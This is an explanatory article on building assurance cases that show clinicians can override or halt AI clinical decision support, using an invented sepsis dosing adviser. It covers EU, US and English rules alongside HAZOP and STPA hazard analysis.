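# Assurance cases for showing that clinicians can override AI decision support

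## What does it mean to show that a clinician can override the system?

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician patient-specific alerts, predictions or recommendations. Many newer systems use machine learning to suggest a diagnosis, a dose or a next step. When hospitals or manufacturers explain why such a system is safe, they often rely heavily on the clinician's ability to reject its advice or switch it off. An assurance case sets out this kind of explanation so that other people can check it. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a stated claim about a system holds in a stated setting. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety.

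### From an alert to an order ready to sign

CDS systems differ in how directly their output affects the patient. An alert only draws the clinician's attention. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), for instance, searches health records for patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by an abnormal response to infection. A review, *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, cites a study of more than 590,000 patient encounters in which hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on a TREWS alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. Teams that respond quickly may also provide better care in other ways, so the alerts may not explain the whole difference. The review reports much poorer results for the widely used Epic Sepsis Model, which caught 33% of cases and was right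 in only 12% of its alerts. A clinician who dismissed every alert from that model would have been right about seven times in eight, so a high override rate does not by itself show that anything has gone wrong.

Some systems go further and recommend a dose. The best-documented example in sepsis is the AI Clinician, a research system from Imperial College London that suggests doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. A doctor still has to decide and write the order. Its developers used reinforcement learning, in which software works out from past cases which sequence of actions tends to earn the highest reward, here survival at 90 days. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how the system, which learned from 17,083 intensive-care patients, cuts each patient's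 stay into four-hour blocks, assigns the patient in each block to one of 750 states, and suggests a dose of each treatment.

Software can also draft the order, so that the clinician only has to sign it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* treats drafting an order set for approval and placing an order autonomously as different levels of agency, even though the dose on the screen may be the same.

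It also matters when the clinician sees the output. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) distinguishes a sequential workflow, in which the clinician reviews the case before seeing the output, from a concurrent one, in which the output is there from the start. Clinicians in the sequential workflow already have an opinion to compare with the advice, but in the concurrent workflow they may never form an independent one.

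### An illustration: the sepsis adviser

Suppose an intensive-care unit uses a sepsis adviser. Every hour it reads the patient's chart, recommends a fluid rate and a vasopressor dose, and drafts the matching order. No pump changes until a clinician confirms the order. Staff can reject the recommendation, with or without entering their own dose. They can cancel a pending order, meaning one that has been confirmed but that the pump has not yet taken up. They can also suspend the adviser across the whole unit.

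*Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) describes ways the AI Clinician could go wrong, and the adviser could go wrong in the same ways. Some fluid losses never reach the electronic record, so the software might recommend more fluid for a patient who is plainly waterlogged to anyone at the bedside. The AI Clinician's model also does not use the patient's earlier states when it selects an action, so it might recommend an abrupt change of vasopressor dose that few clinicians would make. In the illustration, the adviser recommends extra fluid for a waterlogged patient at three in the morning.

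### Rejecting, reversing, halting

A clinician overrides the system by rejecting, replacing or reversing one of its outputs. A halt stops the system altogether for one patient, one ward or a whole organisation. People often use "override" for all of these acts, but the acts need different controls and have different time limits.

Clinicians reject a recommendation before it takes effect. If a nurse declines the extra fluid that the AI recommends, the pump continues at its current rate. That rate may also be wrong, but the AI's recommendation didn't cause it.

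Reversing comes after someone has accepted the advice. Cancelling a pending order is easy because nothing has reached the patient yet. Once the pump has acted, staff can lower a vasopressor dose and its effect soon fades, but no pump control can remove half a litre of fluid already given. The damage may also appear late. *Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) points out that these treatments can change blood pressure at once and kidney function only hours or days later. A clinician may therefore see no reason to reverse a treatment until reversing it would do much less good. For much the same reason, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends placing human oversight before irreversible or high-consequence actions rather than as a nominal review at the end.

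Halting the adviser deals with faults that remain after a clinician rejects a recommendation. If a fault in the data feed caused the three o'clock recommendation, a similar one will arrive at four even if the first is rejected, probably for other patients too. A halt stops these recommendations but also removes any good advice the adviser was giving, so staff must be able to treat sepsis without it.

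### Able to override, does override, and the patient is safer

"The clinician can override the system" may mean that staff are able to override it, that they do so when its advice is wrong, or that overriding it protects the patient. Good evidence for one of these claims can be very weak evidence for the others.

Pan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, describe a physician's autonomy as an accountable capacity to question AI suggestions and to accept, modify or override them. They argue that heavy checking work or pressure from the institution to defer can erode this capacity. On that view, being able to override takes more than a working control and permission to use it. A nurse who has both, but also has eight alarms to deal with and no time, is only partly able to override the system.

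It is harder to show that clinicians do override the system when its advice is wrong. Habli and colleagues describe a dilemma. If clinicians take the time to form their own opinion of every case, the system adds little, but if they accept its advice blindly, their final say protects nobody. This is perhaps too stark, since a clinician can catch some gross errors at a glance, as with the waterlogged patient, without working out the right dose from scratch. Pan and colleagues build on that possibility by proposing brief checks for reversible, low-uncertainty tasks and independent reasoning for dangerous ones. But a brief check catches only obvious errors, and a moderate error in a vasopressor dose may not be obvious. Whether or not the dilemma holds, Habli and colleagues seem right to conclude that safety engineers cannot assure the software in isolation, because the system now includes the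 clinician.

Then there is the patient. An override usually replaces the adviser's dose with a clinician's dose, and the clinician's dose may itself create a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm to a patient. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, give some idea of how often. They defined four hazardous scenarios in sepsis treatment:

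- giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid (at most 20 mL an hour) to a patient with low blood pressure;
- giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure;
- giving no fluid to a patient whose blood pressure and central venous pressure (the pressure in the large veins near the heart, a rough guide to fluid volume) are both low;
- giving the maximum fluid dose to a patient with normal blood pressure who has already accumulated more than ten litres and has a high central venous pressure.

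They then counted how often each scenario occurred in 984,269 recorded decision points. Human clinicians had made one of the four hazardous choices 21,489 times, about 2.2% of the total, and the AI Clinician would have made one 20,079 times.

These figures are enough to show that a clinician overriding the advice does not guarantee that the patient was safe. They do not establish that the software is safer than doctors, because the comparison is retrospective, the thresholds are debatable, and the records leave out context. For example, clinicians in the first scenario left low blood pressure untreated in 53.7% of the cases where it arose, but Festor and colleagues suggest that some of them were knowingly tolerating it in patients who were otherwise fairly well.

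### How override changes with autonomy

So far a person has approved each dose. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a five-level scale, A0 to A4, that shows what happens when that approval is removed. The scale classifies a task and an action within a particular workflow, so one product can be at different levels for different tasks. The right-hand column below applies the scale to the invented sepsis adviser.

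| Level | Name | What overriding the sepsis adviser would mean (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The adviser only displays trends and fluid totals. There is no recommendation to reject, though staff can disregard the display. |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | The adviser recommends a dose. The clinician ignores it and writes a different order. |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The adviser drafts an order that the pump can carry out. The clinician declines it, changes it, or cancels it while it is pending. |
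| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The adviser changes the pump within limits that a clinician has set. Staff must notice a change and interrupt or reverse it, or tighten the limits beforehand. |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The adviser manages the treatment over time and adapts as it goes. Staff have to take over a course of treatment that they did not plan. |

Between A1 and A2, the system begins to prepare actions that a machine can execute, and a person must give explicit, informed authorisation for each case before release. Between A2 and A3, that case-by-case authorisation disappears. This is the larger change for override because it reverses the effect of doing nothing. If the clinician is busy elsewhere, a new dose is blocked at A2 but goes through at A3. Blocking is not always harmless, since a patient whose blood pressure is falling may need the new dose. A2 also keeps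 its advantage only while the authorisation is informed. If a clinician confirms every order by habit, the adviser is in practice operating at A3, even though each order is still confirmed.

Festor and colleagues drew the lines differently in 2021, on a scale from 0 (no AI) to 4 (full autonomy with no human backup). At level 2, the AI changes drug doses while doctors continually check, and the scale still assigns the final decision to the human. Under Liu and Liu's test, a pump that changes a dose without approval for that case has crossed into delegation, even if a doctor is watching closely. Liu and Liu's test seems more useful for an argument about override, because watching and approving fail in different ways. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also puts its critical transition at delegated execution.

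Clinicians already delegate some actions to AI. UpDoc, which US regulators cleared in 2025, gives insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes within targets and limits that clinicians set, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*. That looks like A3 on Liu and Liu's scale, with clinicians exercising much of their control when they choose the limits. Sepsis dosing is less suited to delegation. Pan and colleagues class chemotherapy dosing as a task that hospitals should not delegate, and the features they list for such tasks, including time-critical consequences and potentially irreversible harm, also fit vasopressors. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* finds that most evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment is retrospective, and accepts decision support at this stage but not unsupervised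 use. The invented adviser therefore stays at A2.

The scale is a proposal. Liu and Liu say their worked examples do not establish that any delegated action is safe, and that independent evaluators have not yet checked whether different people would assign the same level to the same system.

### Risk, functional safety and a very small assurance case

Engineers start from hazards and assess the risk of each, which combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A risk control is any measure that lowers the risk. In a 2022 study, Festor and colleagues tried a risk control inside the software by retraining the AI Clinician with a penalty for each of the hazardous choices. Its hazardous recommendations fell from 20,079 to 18,929, and something outside the model has to deal with those that remain.

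In the illustration, the clinician's override is a protective function. It belongs to functional safety, the part of safety that depends on such functions working when needed, as a sprinkler must during a fire. The adviser's protective function is unusual because it consists of a screen, an order queue, a link to a pump and a tired clinician. Engineers commonly grade protective functions by how rarely they fail, using bands called safety integrity levels, but a person is hard to grade this way.

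An assurance case explains why people should believe that the protection works. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, US guidance says that a case should include at least a claim about the device, an argument that supports the claim, and evidence that supports the argument. In a short case for the invented adviser, the claim might be that cancelling a pending order on this unit prevents the pump from acting on it. The argument would be that the pump accepts dose changes only from the order queue, so an order that has left the queue cannot reach it. The evidence would be a test on the unit's own equipment in which staff cancelled 300 pending orders at varied moments and no pump changed its dose.

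With the argument laid out this way, a critic can see what to question, such as whether the pump can take instructions by any other route, whether the testers cut the network halfway through a cancellation, and whether the software has changed since the tests. Even if all the answers are good, the case shows only that staff are able to cancel orders. To show that they cancel the right ones, the hospital would need evidence of how people respond to wrong advice.

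Safety cases are much older than medical AI. They go back to the nuclear industry of the 1950s, and Maxwell and Marciano write that the oil, nuclear and rail industries developed them in response to high-profile inquiries into their safety failures. Much of their present structure comes from work in the 1990s by researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard, who drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of informal argument. Medicine first used safety cases for equipment. After many reports of software errors, failed alarms and wrong infusion rates, the US Food and Drug Administration recommended them for infusion pumps, in draft guidance in 2010 and final guidance in 2014. Under the guidance, the pump system includes the patient, the user, the network and the clinical setting, which is close to what Habli and colleagues later said about AI. Clinical care was slower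 to adopt safety cases. THIS Institute, which studies improvement in health care, describes a programme that ran from 2011 to 2016 as the first documented attempt to apply them to clinical pathways. The Health Foundation, the charity that funded the programme, had already warned that safety cases in health care might become a paper exercise, stop reflecting everyday practice or be written by the wrong people. A case for the sepsis adviser that no night nurse had helped to write would be open to all of those objections.

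## What do laws and standards require?

Some rules, such as the EU's AI Act, require that people can override an AI system. Others, such as England's clinical safety standards and the US guidance on infusion pumps, require a manufacturer or hospital to argue, with evidence, that its software or equipment is safe. Very few require both, so a hospital that wants an assurance case showing that its clinicians can override AI has to draw on texts written for different purposes.

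### The EU AI Act requires an override

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). A provider develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses it professionally. For the invented sepsis adviser, the manufacturer would be the provider and the hospital would be the deployer.

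Article 14(4) lists what the provider must enable the overseers to do:

- (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies. In the illustration, staff would need to know that the adviser cannot see fluid losses that nobody charted.
- (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny. The Act singles out systems that give people recommendations to act on, as the adviser does.
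- (c) Interpret the output correctly. A nurse must be able to tell whether a figure on the adviser's screen is the next hour's fluid or the running total.
- (d) Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) Intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Point (d) covers rejecting, replacing and reversing advice, and point (e) covers halting. But point (d) mentions reversing only the output, not the effects of treatment the patient has already received.

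The duty concerns what staff are able to do, and it applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could plausibly satisfy point (b) with an on-screen warning and a training module, even if night staff kept confirming every order unread. Article 14(2) makes that harder to defend, because oversight must also address reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Act's definition of such misuse covers use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Confirming orders by habit arguably fits that definition if the instructions tell staff to check each dose.

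The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In the illustration, the manufacturer might show each recommended dose beside the current one on screen, and tell the hospital to have a second nurse check any large change. The manufacturer can test the screen, but only the hospital can find out whether a second nurse is available at night.

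The Act does not require anyone to bring this evidence together in an assurance case. Providers must keep technical documentation, which under Annex IV includes an assessment of the oversight measures that Article 14 requires. A structured argument could meet that requirement, but a well-annotated list of features probably could too.

### The hospital's duties

The European Commission's *Article 26* (text of May 2026) requires the hospital, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A nurse who has to ring a consultant before suspending the sepsis adviser lacks the authority to halt it, even if the button works. "Support" is vaguer and could reasonably include enough colleagues on the shift, but Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

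The hospital must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to believe that using the adviser as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. To suspend use, the hospital needs a way to halt the adviser everywhere it runs, not just at one bedside.

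The hospital must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them. The logs could help show how often staff decline a recommendation. But they may not record when a nurse ignores the system's advice and changes the pump by hand, so the hospital would have to compare them with the pump's records.

### When the Act applies to medical devices

Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply to medical-device software. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment decisions, and on 2 August 2028 for products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, which include the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation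 of the EU AI Act* gives the same two dates, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* confirms that they also cover the deployer's duties.

This assumes that the software is high-risk, which for a device depends on whether the device rules require third-party assessment. They generally do for software that informs treatment decisions, so the sepsis adviser would almost certainly be high-risk.

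Some products will stay outside the rules for longer. If a manufacturer lawfully put even one unit of a model on the market before the start date, the Omnibus lets it continue selling that model without additional obligations, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a sepsis adviser in 2029 that has never had to meet Article 14. A manufacturer that often retrains its model might find this exemption hard to keep. The original Act also gave systems intended for public authorities a final deadline of August 2030, which may matter for public hospitals.

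From 2028 the AI Act and the MDR will apply together. Lawmakers moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, where the AI Act applies mainly through sector law, but left medical devices in Section A. Team-NB's *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* explains that the Act's requirements therefore apply directly to devices. Team-NB represents notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess devices before sale, and expects them to check both sets of requirements in one procedure. Manufacturers can also build the Act's risk and quality management into their existing MDR processes.

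The Omnibus leaves open how far Article 14 will apply to medical devices. A new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where a law such as the MDR gives equivalent or better protection, provided that overall protection does not fall. The Commission must adopt the details by 2 August 2027. The articles covered include Article 14 but not Article 26, so the Commission could ease the manufacturer's oversight duties while leaving the hospital's unchanged. Limiting the override requirement itself would be difficult to justify, because the MDR obliges manufacturers to reduce risks, including those from use error, but has no direct counterpart to the power to disregard an output.

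The Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise the device rules would make those rules the primary framework for medical devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

### The US test: can the clinician check the advice?

The FDA's guidance on CDS does not require an override. The agency instead uses the clinician's ability to check the advice to help decide whether software is a medical device at all. Its current interpretation is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January 2026 and reissued on 29 January with a minor correction. The four criteria, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes in full, come from a 2016 statute. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all of them:

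1. It does not process medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a continuous heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

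The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating who the software is for, which inputs it needs, and how they built and validated the algorithm. The output should also include relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or corrupted data. The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails this criterion because users may not have time to read the explanation. It adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently.

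The 2022 guidance put the time limit in the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that moving it has not changed the FDA's overall approach, and that the agency still has not defined "time critical".

The invented sepsis adviser would probably fail the first, third and fourth criteria, because it works from hourly data and recommends a single dose for patients who may be getting worse quickly. One FDA example of software that can fall outside device regulation reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several options for intravenous fluid. The FDA counts software that reads hourly oxygen and heart-rate measurements and alerts staff to deterioration as a device, partly because it treats those hourly readings as a pattern. Its examples of devices also include software that detects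 sepsis and raises an alarm.

This filter seems sensible, because a manufacturer can't keep urgent software out of regulation just by pointing out that the doctor is free to say no. But the test is about what the software is intended to do, so developers whose software passes do not have to show that clinicians actually review the advice. The FDA says only that they may need usability testing in some cases. For software that fails, the guidance does not cover which other device requirements apply, so it does not explain how a manufacturer should show that an override works.

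### Where an argument is compulsory, or nearly so

The FDA's 2014 guidance on infusion pumps recommends that companies submit a safety assurance case when they seek clearance for a pump. In the illustration, the pump might come with an assurance case but the adviser that recommends its doses might not. The guidance is not binding and was not written with AI recommendations in mind.

England requires a safety argument from both the manufacturer and the hospital. The standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy them. Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and their controls, and produce a clinical safety case report setting out the argument and evidence for safety. The manufacturer of the AI adviser might argue in its report that staff can cancel any pending order. The hospital would have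 to argue that this remains true on its own network, with its own pumps and staff.

Neither standard specifically requires an override. An override enters the safety case when someone lists it in the hazard log as a control, and they must then justify relying on it. This is an advantage over only requiring a stop button, but only if the person reviewing the log asks how the override would work in practice.

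Health and care bodies must currently only "have regard to" DCB0129 and DCB0160, as NHS England explains in the supporting information for its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* (2026), although the review's consultation page calls the standards mandatory. The current versions date from 2018. Parliament has since created a duty to comply with information standards and made it possible to extend that duty to IT suppliers, and NHS England expects future revisions to use these powers.

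The consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026. In 11 earlier focus groups, participants supported keeping the requirements mandatory, said current enforcement was insufficient, and named AI governance as one of the critical gaps. NHS England plans to publish a response report with its proposed approach to revising the standards. Any specific requirement for overriding AI advice would have to come from that revision.

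ISO/TS 81001-2-1:2025 is an international technical specification on using assurance cases for the safety and security of health software and health IT systems. A manufacturer and a hospital can use it to give their arguments a common structure, but they still have to decide whether the case should cover the clinician's override. The specification is voluntary unless a regulator or contract makes it binding.

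### Standards for managing risk and testing use

Much of the evidence for such a case would come from two older standards. ISO 14971, the main risk management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them, and check what risk remains. It ranks controls in order of preference, with safe design first, then protective measures in the device, then information for safety, such as warnings and training.

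An override's place in that order depends on how it works. A function that reliably cancels a pending order is a protective measure. An instruction to check every dose is information for safety, the weakest and least preferred type of control, and a manufacturer that counts on a watchful nurse is relying mainly on this type. ISO 14971 also requires manufacturers to verify that each control is in place and effective, and a screenshot of the cancel button does not show that the button is effective.

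IEC 62366-1, the usability engineering standard, requires manufacturers to identify foreseeable use errors that could cause harm, design the interface to reduce them, and evaluate the finished interface with representative users. In a test of the adviser, nurses might have to cancel an order while alarms sound and a colleague interrupts them. This could reveal a confusing button or a hidden menu, but it would reveal misplaced trust only if some of the recommendations were wrong, and a manufacturer could easily use only good advice in the test.

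The 2023 *AI Assessment Catalog* from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS comes closer to combining an override with an assurance argument. It is a voluntary guide in which developers analyse risks, set criteria, document their measures and then assess the result as a whole. It bases its criteria for a stop function on a robot safety standard. On industrial machinery, an emergency stop normally takes priority over every other command, and resetting it must not restart the machine by itself. A hospital could sensibly expect the same of a halted sepsis adviser. The comparison is limited, though, because stopping a robot arm usually removes the danger, while a patient with sepsis still needs treatment after the adviser stops.

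### No pass mark, and a problem of verification

None of these texts sets a minimum rate at which clinicians must catch wrong advice. Article 14 requires "effective" oversight without giving a figure. ISO 14971 leaves manufacturers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and IEC 62366-1 has no maximum error rate for user tests. The general functional safety standard, IEC 61508, sets numerical targets for protective functions, but not for how often clinicians should notice a bad recommendation.

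The EU has also moved away from a fixed standard for staff knowledge. Since July 2026, the AI Act has required providers and deployers to support their staff's AI literacy, but it explicitly does not require them to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

Two hospitals might have the same button, training certificates and written policy, yet staff in one might reject 95% of the sepsis adviser's dangerous recommendations while staff in the other reject 60%. Article 14(4) of the AI Act does not clearly distinguish between them. A single pass mark for all of medicine would make little sense, since missing a tenfold vasopressor error is much more serious than missing a slightly high fluid rate. Technical standards under the Act could still provide test methods, but their delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

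Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system, but Bauer (2026) argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that a regulator can verify that ability "no better than a client can". Regulators can see that a hospital assigned and trained someone, but this is poor evidence that the person would reject bad advice. Bauer, who declares that he runs a compliance consultancy, cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament injuries from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

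That experiment partly undercuts Bauer's claim. It measured how clinicians responded to AI advice, and a regulator could ask a hospital to run a similar test with deliberately wrong recommendations. He makes a stronger point when he argues that clinicians gradually become less able to override a good system, presumably because they get little practice at disagreeing with it. A test may therefore reveal little about how the same staff would respond months later.

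Bauer's alternative is for providers to promise compensation if the human backup fails. If *v* is the value at stake and *θ* is the probability that anyone can prove the failure afterwards, the promised sum must be at least *v*/*θ* to compensate the client fully on average. If *θ* is 0.5, the provider must promise twice the value at stake, and courts may refuse to enforce a sum so far above the actual loss. Bauer developed the model for expert services in general. In sepsis care, *θ* could be very low, because many patients die even with good treatment and it is hard to prove that one missed override changed the outcome. If *θ* were 0.1, the provider would have to promise ten times *v*.

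## How can an override fail?

Before anyone can test an override, they have to decide what would count as a failure. The claim that "the clinician can override the system" is too general for this. Hazard analysis breaks the claim into specific ways it could be false, such as a nurse cancelling an order just after the pump has acted on it, and engineers can then write a requirement to deal with each one. Analysts can use HAZOP to go through a task step by step and look for departures from what should happen. They can also use STPA, which models the clinician, the software and the patient as a control loop, to look for ways control could break down.

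### HAZOP: guide words for each step

The chemical industry developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team divides a process into steps and applies a fixed list of guide words to each step. The guide words in IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001, revised 2016) include "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". Teams also use words such as "late" and "other than".

In the illustration, one step is "the nurse cancels a pending order". With "no", the nurse never cancels it. With "late", the nurse cancels it after the pump has taken it up. With "other than", the nurse might cancel an order for the patient in the next bed, and with "more", the nurse might cancel a vasopressor order the patient needs along with the fluid order. For each deviation, the team records the possible causes, the effects, any existing protection and any design changes needed. The guide words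 only prompt people to think, so the results depend heavily on who takes part.

An override can fail when the model recommends a sharp change in dose and the doctor accepts it, perhaps because of automation bias. *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare* (Jia, 2021) lists this among 19 possible causes of a sudden change between consecutive doses, ranging from a kinked line to another patient's test results. The list comes from an analysis of a research model that recommends vasopressor doses in sepsis, using SHARD, a version of HAZOP adapted for software. Two safety engineers, two machine learning engineers and an intensive-care consultant identified six hazards, including the sudden change. They then traced its causes backwards from the nurse giving the drug to the doctor's final decision, the model's recommendation and the patient data.

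Jia's six safety requirements all concern the model. The main one is that sudden changes in the recommended dose should be "close to clinician practice". In records from 2,160 test patients, clinicians changed the dose by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in one step for 3% of patients, and the original model would have done so for 35%. Jia retrained the model with the latest dose change as an input and a penalty for large jumps, which reduced the model's rate to 8%. She considered the requirement met, although 8% is nearly three times the clinicians' rate. A requirement for an override should be specific enough to prevent disagreement about whether it has been met.

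Her analysis also omits some of the doctor's possible errors. It attributes late decisions only to late or missing recommendations, and it doesn't include the case where a doctor rejects good advice and chooses a worse dose.

### STPA: the override as a control action

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) makes these gaps easier to find because it treats the clinician's decisions as control actions that can be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) divides the method into four steps.

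The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the sepsis adviser, the loss is harm to the patient, and one hazard is that the patient is receiving a vasopressor dose that does not suit their blood pressure.

They then draw the control structure. The adviser sends recommendations to the clinician, who can confirm, reject or replace them, cancel a pending order, or suspend the adviser. Confirmed orders go to the pump, which changes the patient's treatment. Information comes back through the chart, the pump display and the patient's appearance. A clinician who looks only at the adviser's screen will miss an uncharted fluid loss, but a nurse at the bedside might notice it.

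In the third step, the analysts look for four kinds of unsafe control action:

- someone does not give a control action that is needed;
- someone gives one that causes a hazard;
- someone gives one too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- a continuing action stops too soon or lasts too long.

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) classifies a person's failure to overturn a wrong recommendation as a needed action that was not given.

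Each entry has to state the context, because whether confirming an order is safe depends on it. For example, confirming extra fluid is unsafe when the patient already has too much fluid. The context must be the patient's actual condition, whatever the nurse believes about it. Analysts consider the nurse's beliefs in the fourth step, when they work out why an unsafe action might happen. The nurse may have trusted the adviser, misread the screen or had no time to look, and each of these needs a different remedy.

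The fourth step also covers safe actions that have no effect. Leveson and Thomas distinguish control from obedience, since a person or machine might not carry out an instruction. For an override, this means checking that the pump did what the nurse told it to.

Leveson and Thomas describe the four categories as provably complete, but a team using them can still overlook a context in which an action would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas also do not let analysts drop an unsafe action just because a safeguard exists, since the safeguard might fail in the worst case. This rule is especially useful for clinical AI, where the safeguard is often the clinician. The AI's developers must keep a dangerous recommendation on the list even if a nurse could reject it, and the hospital must keep a missed rejection on the list even if a consultant will review the chart in the morning.

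### A hazard table for the sepsis adviser

Engineers can use the two methods together. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) did so in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, for a robot that holds patients in position during breast X-rays. Either the patient or the radiographer can stop the robot. The team found that many of the hazards came from mistimed actions and from people misreading the state of the system, without any component failing. Their requirements are therefore meant to make safety depend less on people acting at the right time and reading the system correctly.

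The table below applies the same approach to the invented sepsis adviser. All the time limits are illustrative.

| How the override fails | Example | Prompt | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | A nurse confirms extra fluid for a waterlogged patient. | HAZOP "no"; STPA "not given when needed" | Staff cannot confirm a fluid increase without a bedside fluid assessment from the past hour. |
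| Given too late | A nurse cancels a fluid order after the pump has taken it up. | HAZOP "late"; STPA "too late" | The pump waits 60 seconds before acting on a fluid increase, and the screen shows the time left. |
| Given against correct advice | A doctor rejects a vasopressor increase that the patient needs. | STPA "given, and causes a hazard" | If blood pressure stays below target for ten minutes after a rejection, the system pages a clinician. |
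| Replaced with a wrong dose | A doctor rejects the advice and enters a dose ten times too high. | HAZOP "other than" | A dose above the unit's limit needs a second clinician's approval. |
| Given but not carried out | A nurse cancels an order, but the network loses the message and the pump acts on the order. | STPA step four | The screen shows "cancelled" only when the order queue confirms that it has removed the order. An alarm sounds if no confirmation arrives within five seconds. |
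| Halt leaves pending orders running | Staff suspend the adviser, but the pump acts on three orders confirmed earlier. | HAZOP "less"; STPA "insufficient action" | Suspending the adviser holds every pending order until a clinician confirms or cancels it. |
| Halt ends too soon | The adviser restarts after an update while its data feed is still faulty. | STPA "stopped too soon" | The adviser stays suspended until an authorised person restarts it. |

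Some of these requirements have drawbacks. A 60-second wait gives a nurse time to reconsider extra fluid, but the same wait for vasopressors could delay an urgently needed dose. Vasopressors are also easier to reverse, so the wait in the table is only for fluid.

A hospital could try to prevent wrong rejections by requiring a written reason for every rejection, but that would also discourage staff from rejecting bad advice. It could instead page a clinician if the patient's blood pressure stays low after a rejection. Staff could then still reject advice easily, and the clinician could deal with the consequences if the rejection was a mistake.

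The requirement for a bedside assessment depends most on staff behavior. A nurse could copy the previous entry without looking at the patient, so the hospital would still need evidence of how often staff accept wrong advice. The requirement for a cancelled order is easier to test if the testers also interrupt the network.

### The 2026 study of computer-aided diagnosis

Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, used STPA to study how clinicians work with diagnostic AI. Their control structure includes the clinician, the diagnostic system and a module that explains its output. They excluded faults in the data and the algorithm. They identified 12 unsafe control actions and 22 scenarios that could cause them. The unsafe actions include clinicians failing to verify a diagnosis and disregarding the AI entirely.

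From these they derived six design guidelines:

- present explanations clearly and in clinically relevant terms;
- show the system's status and its confidence in the diagnosis;
- let clinicians ask for further explanation;
- encourage appropriate trust, for example with prompts to reflect and reminders to verify;
- keep explanations consistent and point out any disagreement between them;
- limit the mental effort needed to use the system.

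Each guideline traces back to particular unsafe actions, so a reviewer can see why it is there. The starting point of the analysis is weaker. Its first hazard is that the clinician relies too heavily on the system, and the matching constraint is that the clinician must not do so. Under Leveson and Thomas's rules, a hazard should describe a state of the whole system, so overreliance is a cause rather than a hazard. The constraint also gives a designer nothing to build or test, although the guidelines partly make up for this by translating it into screen features.

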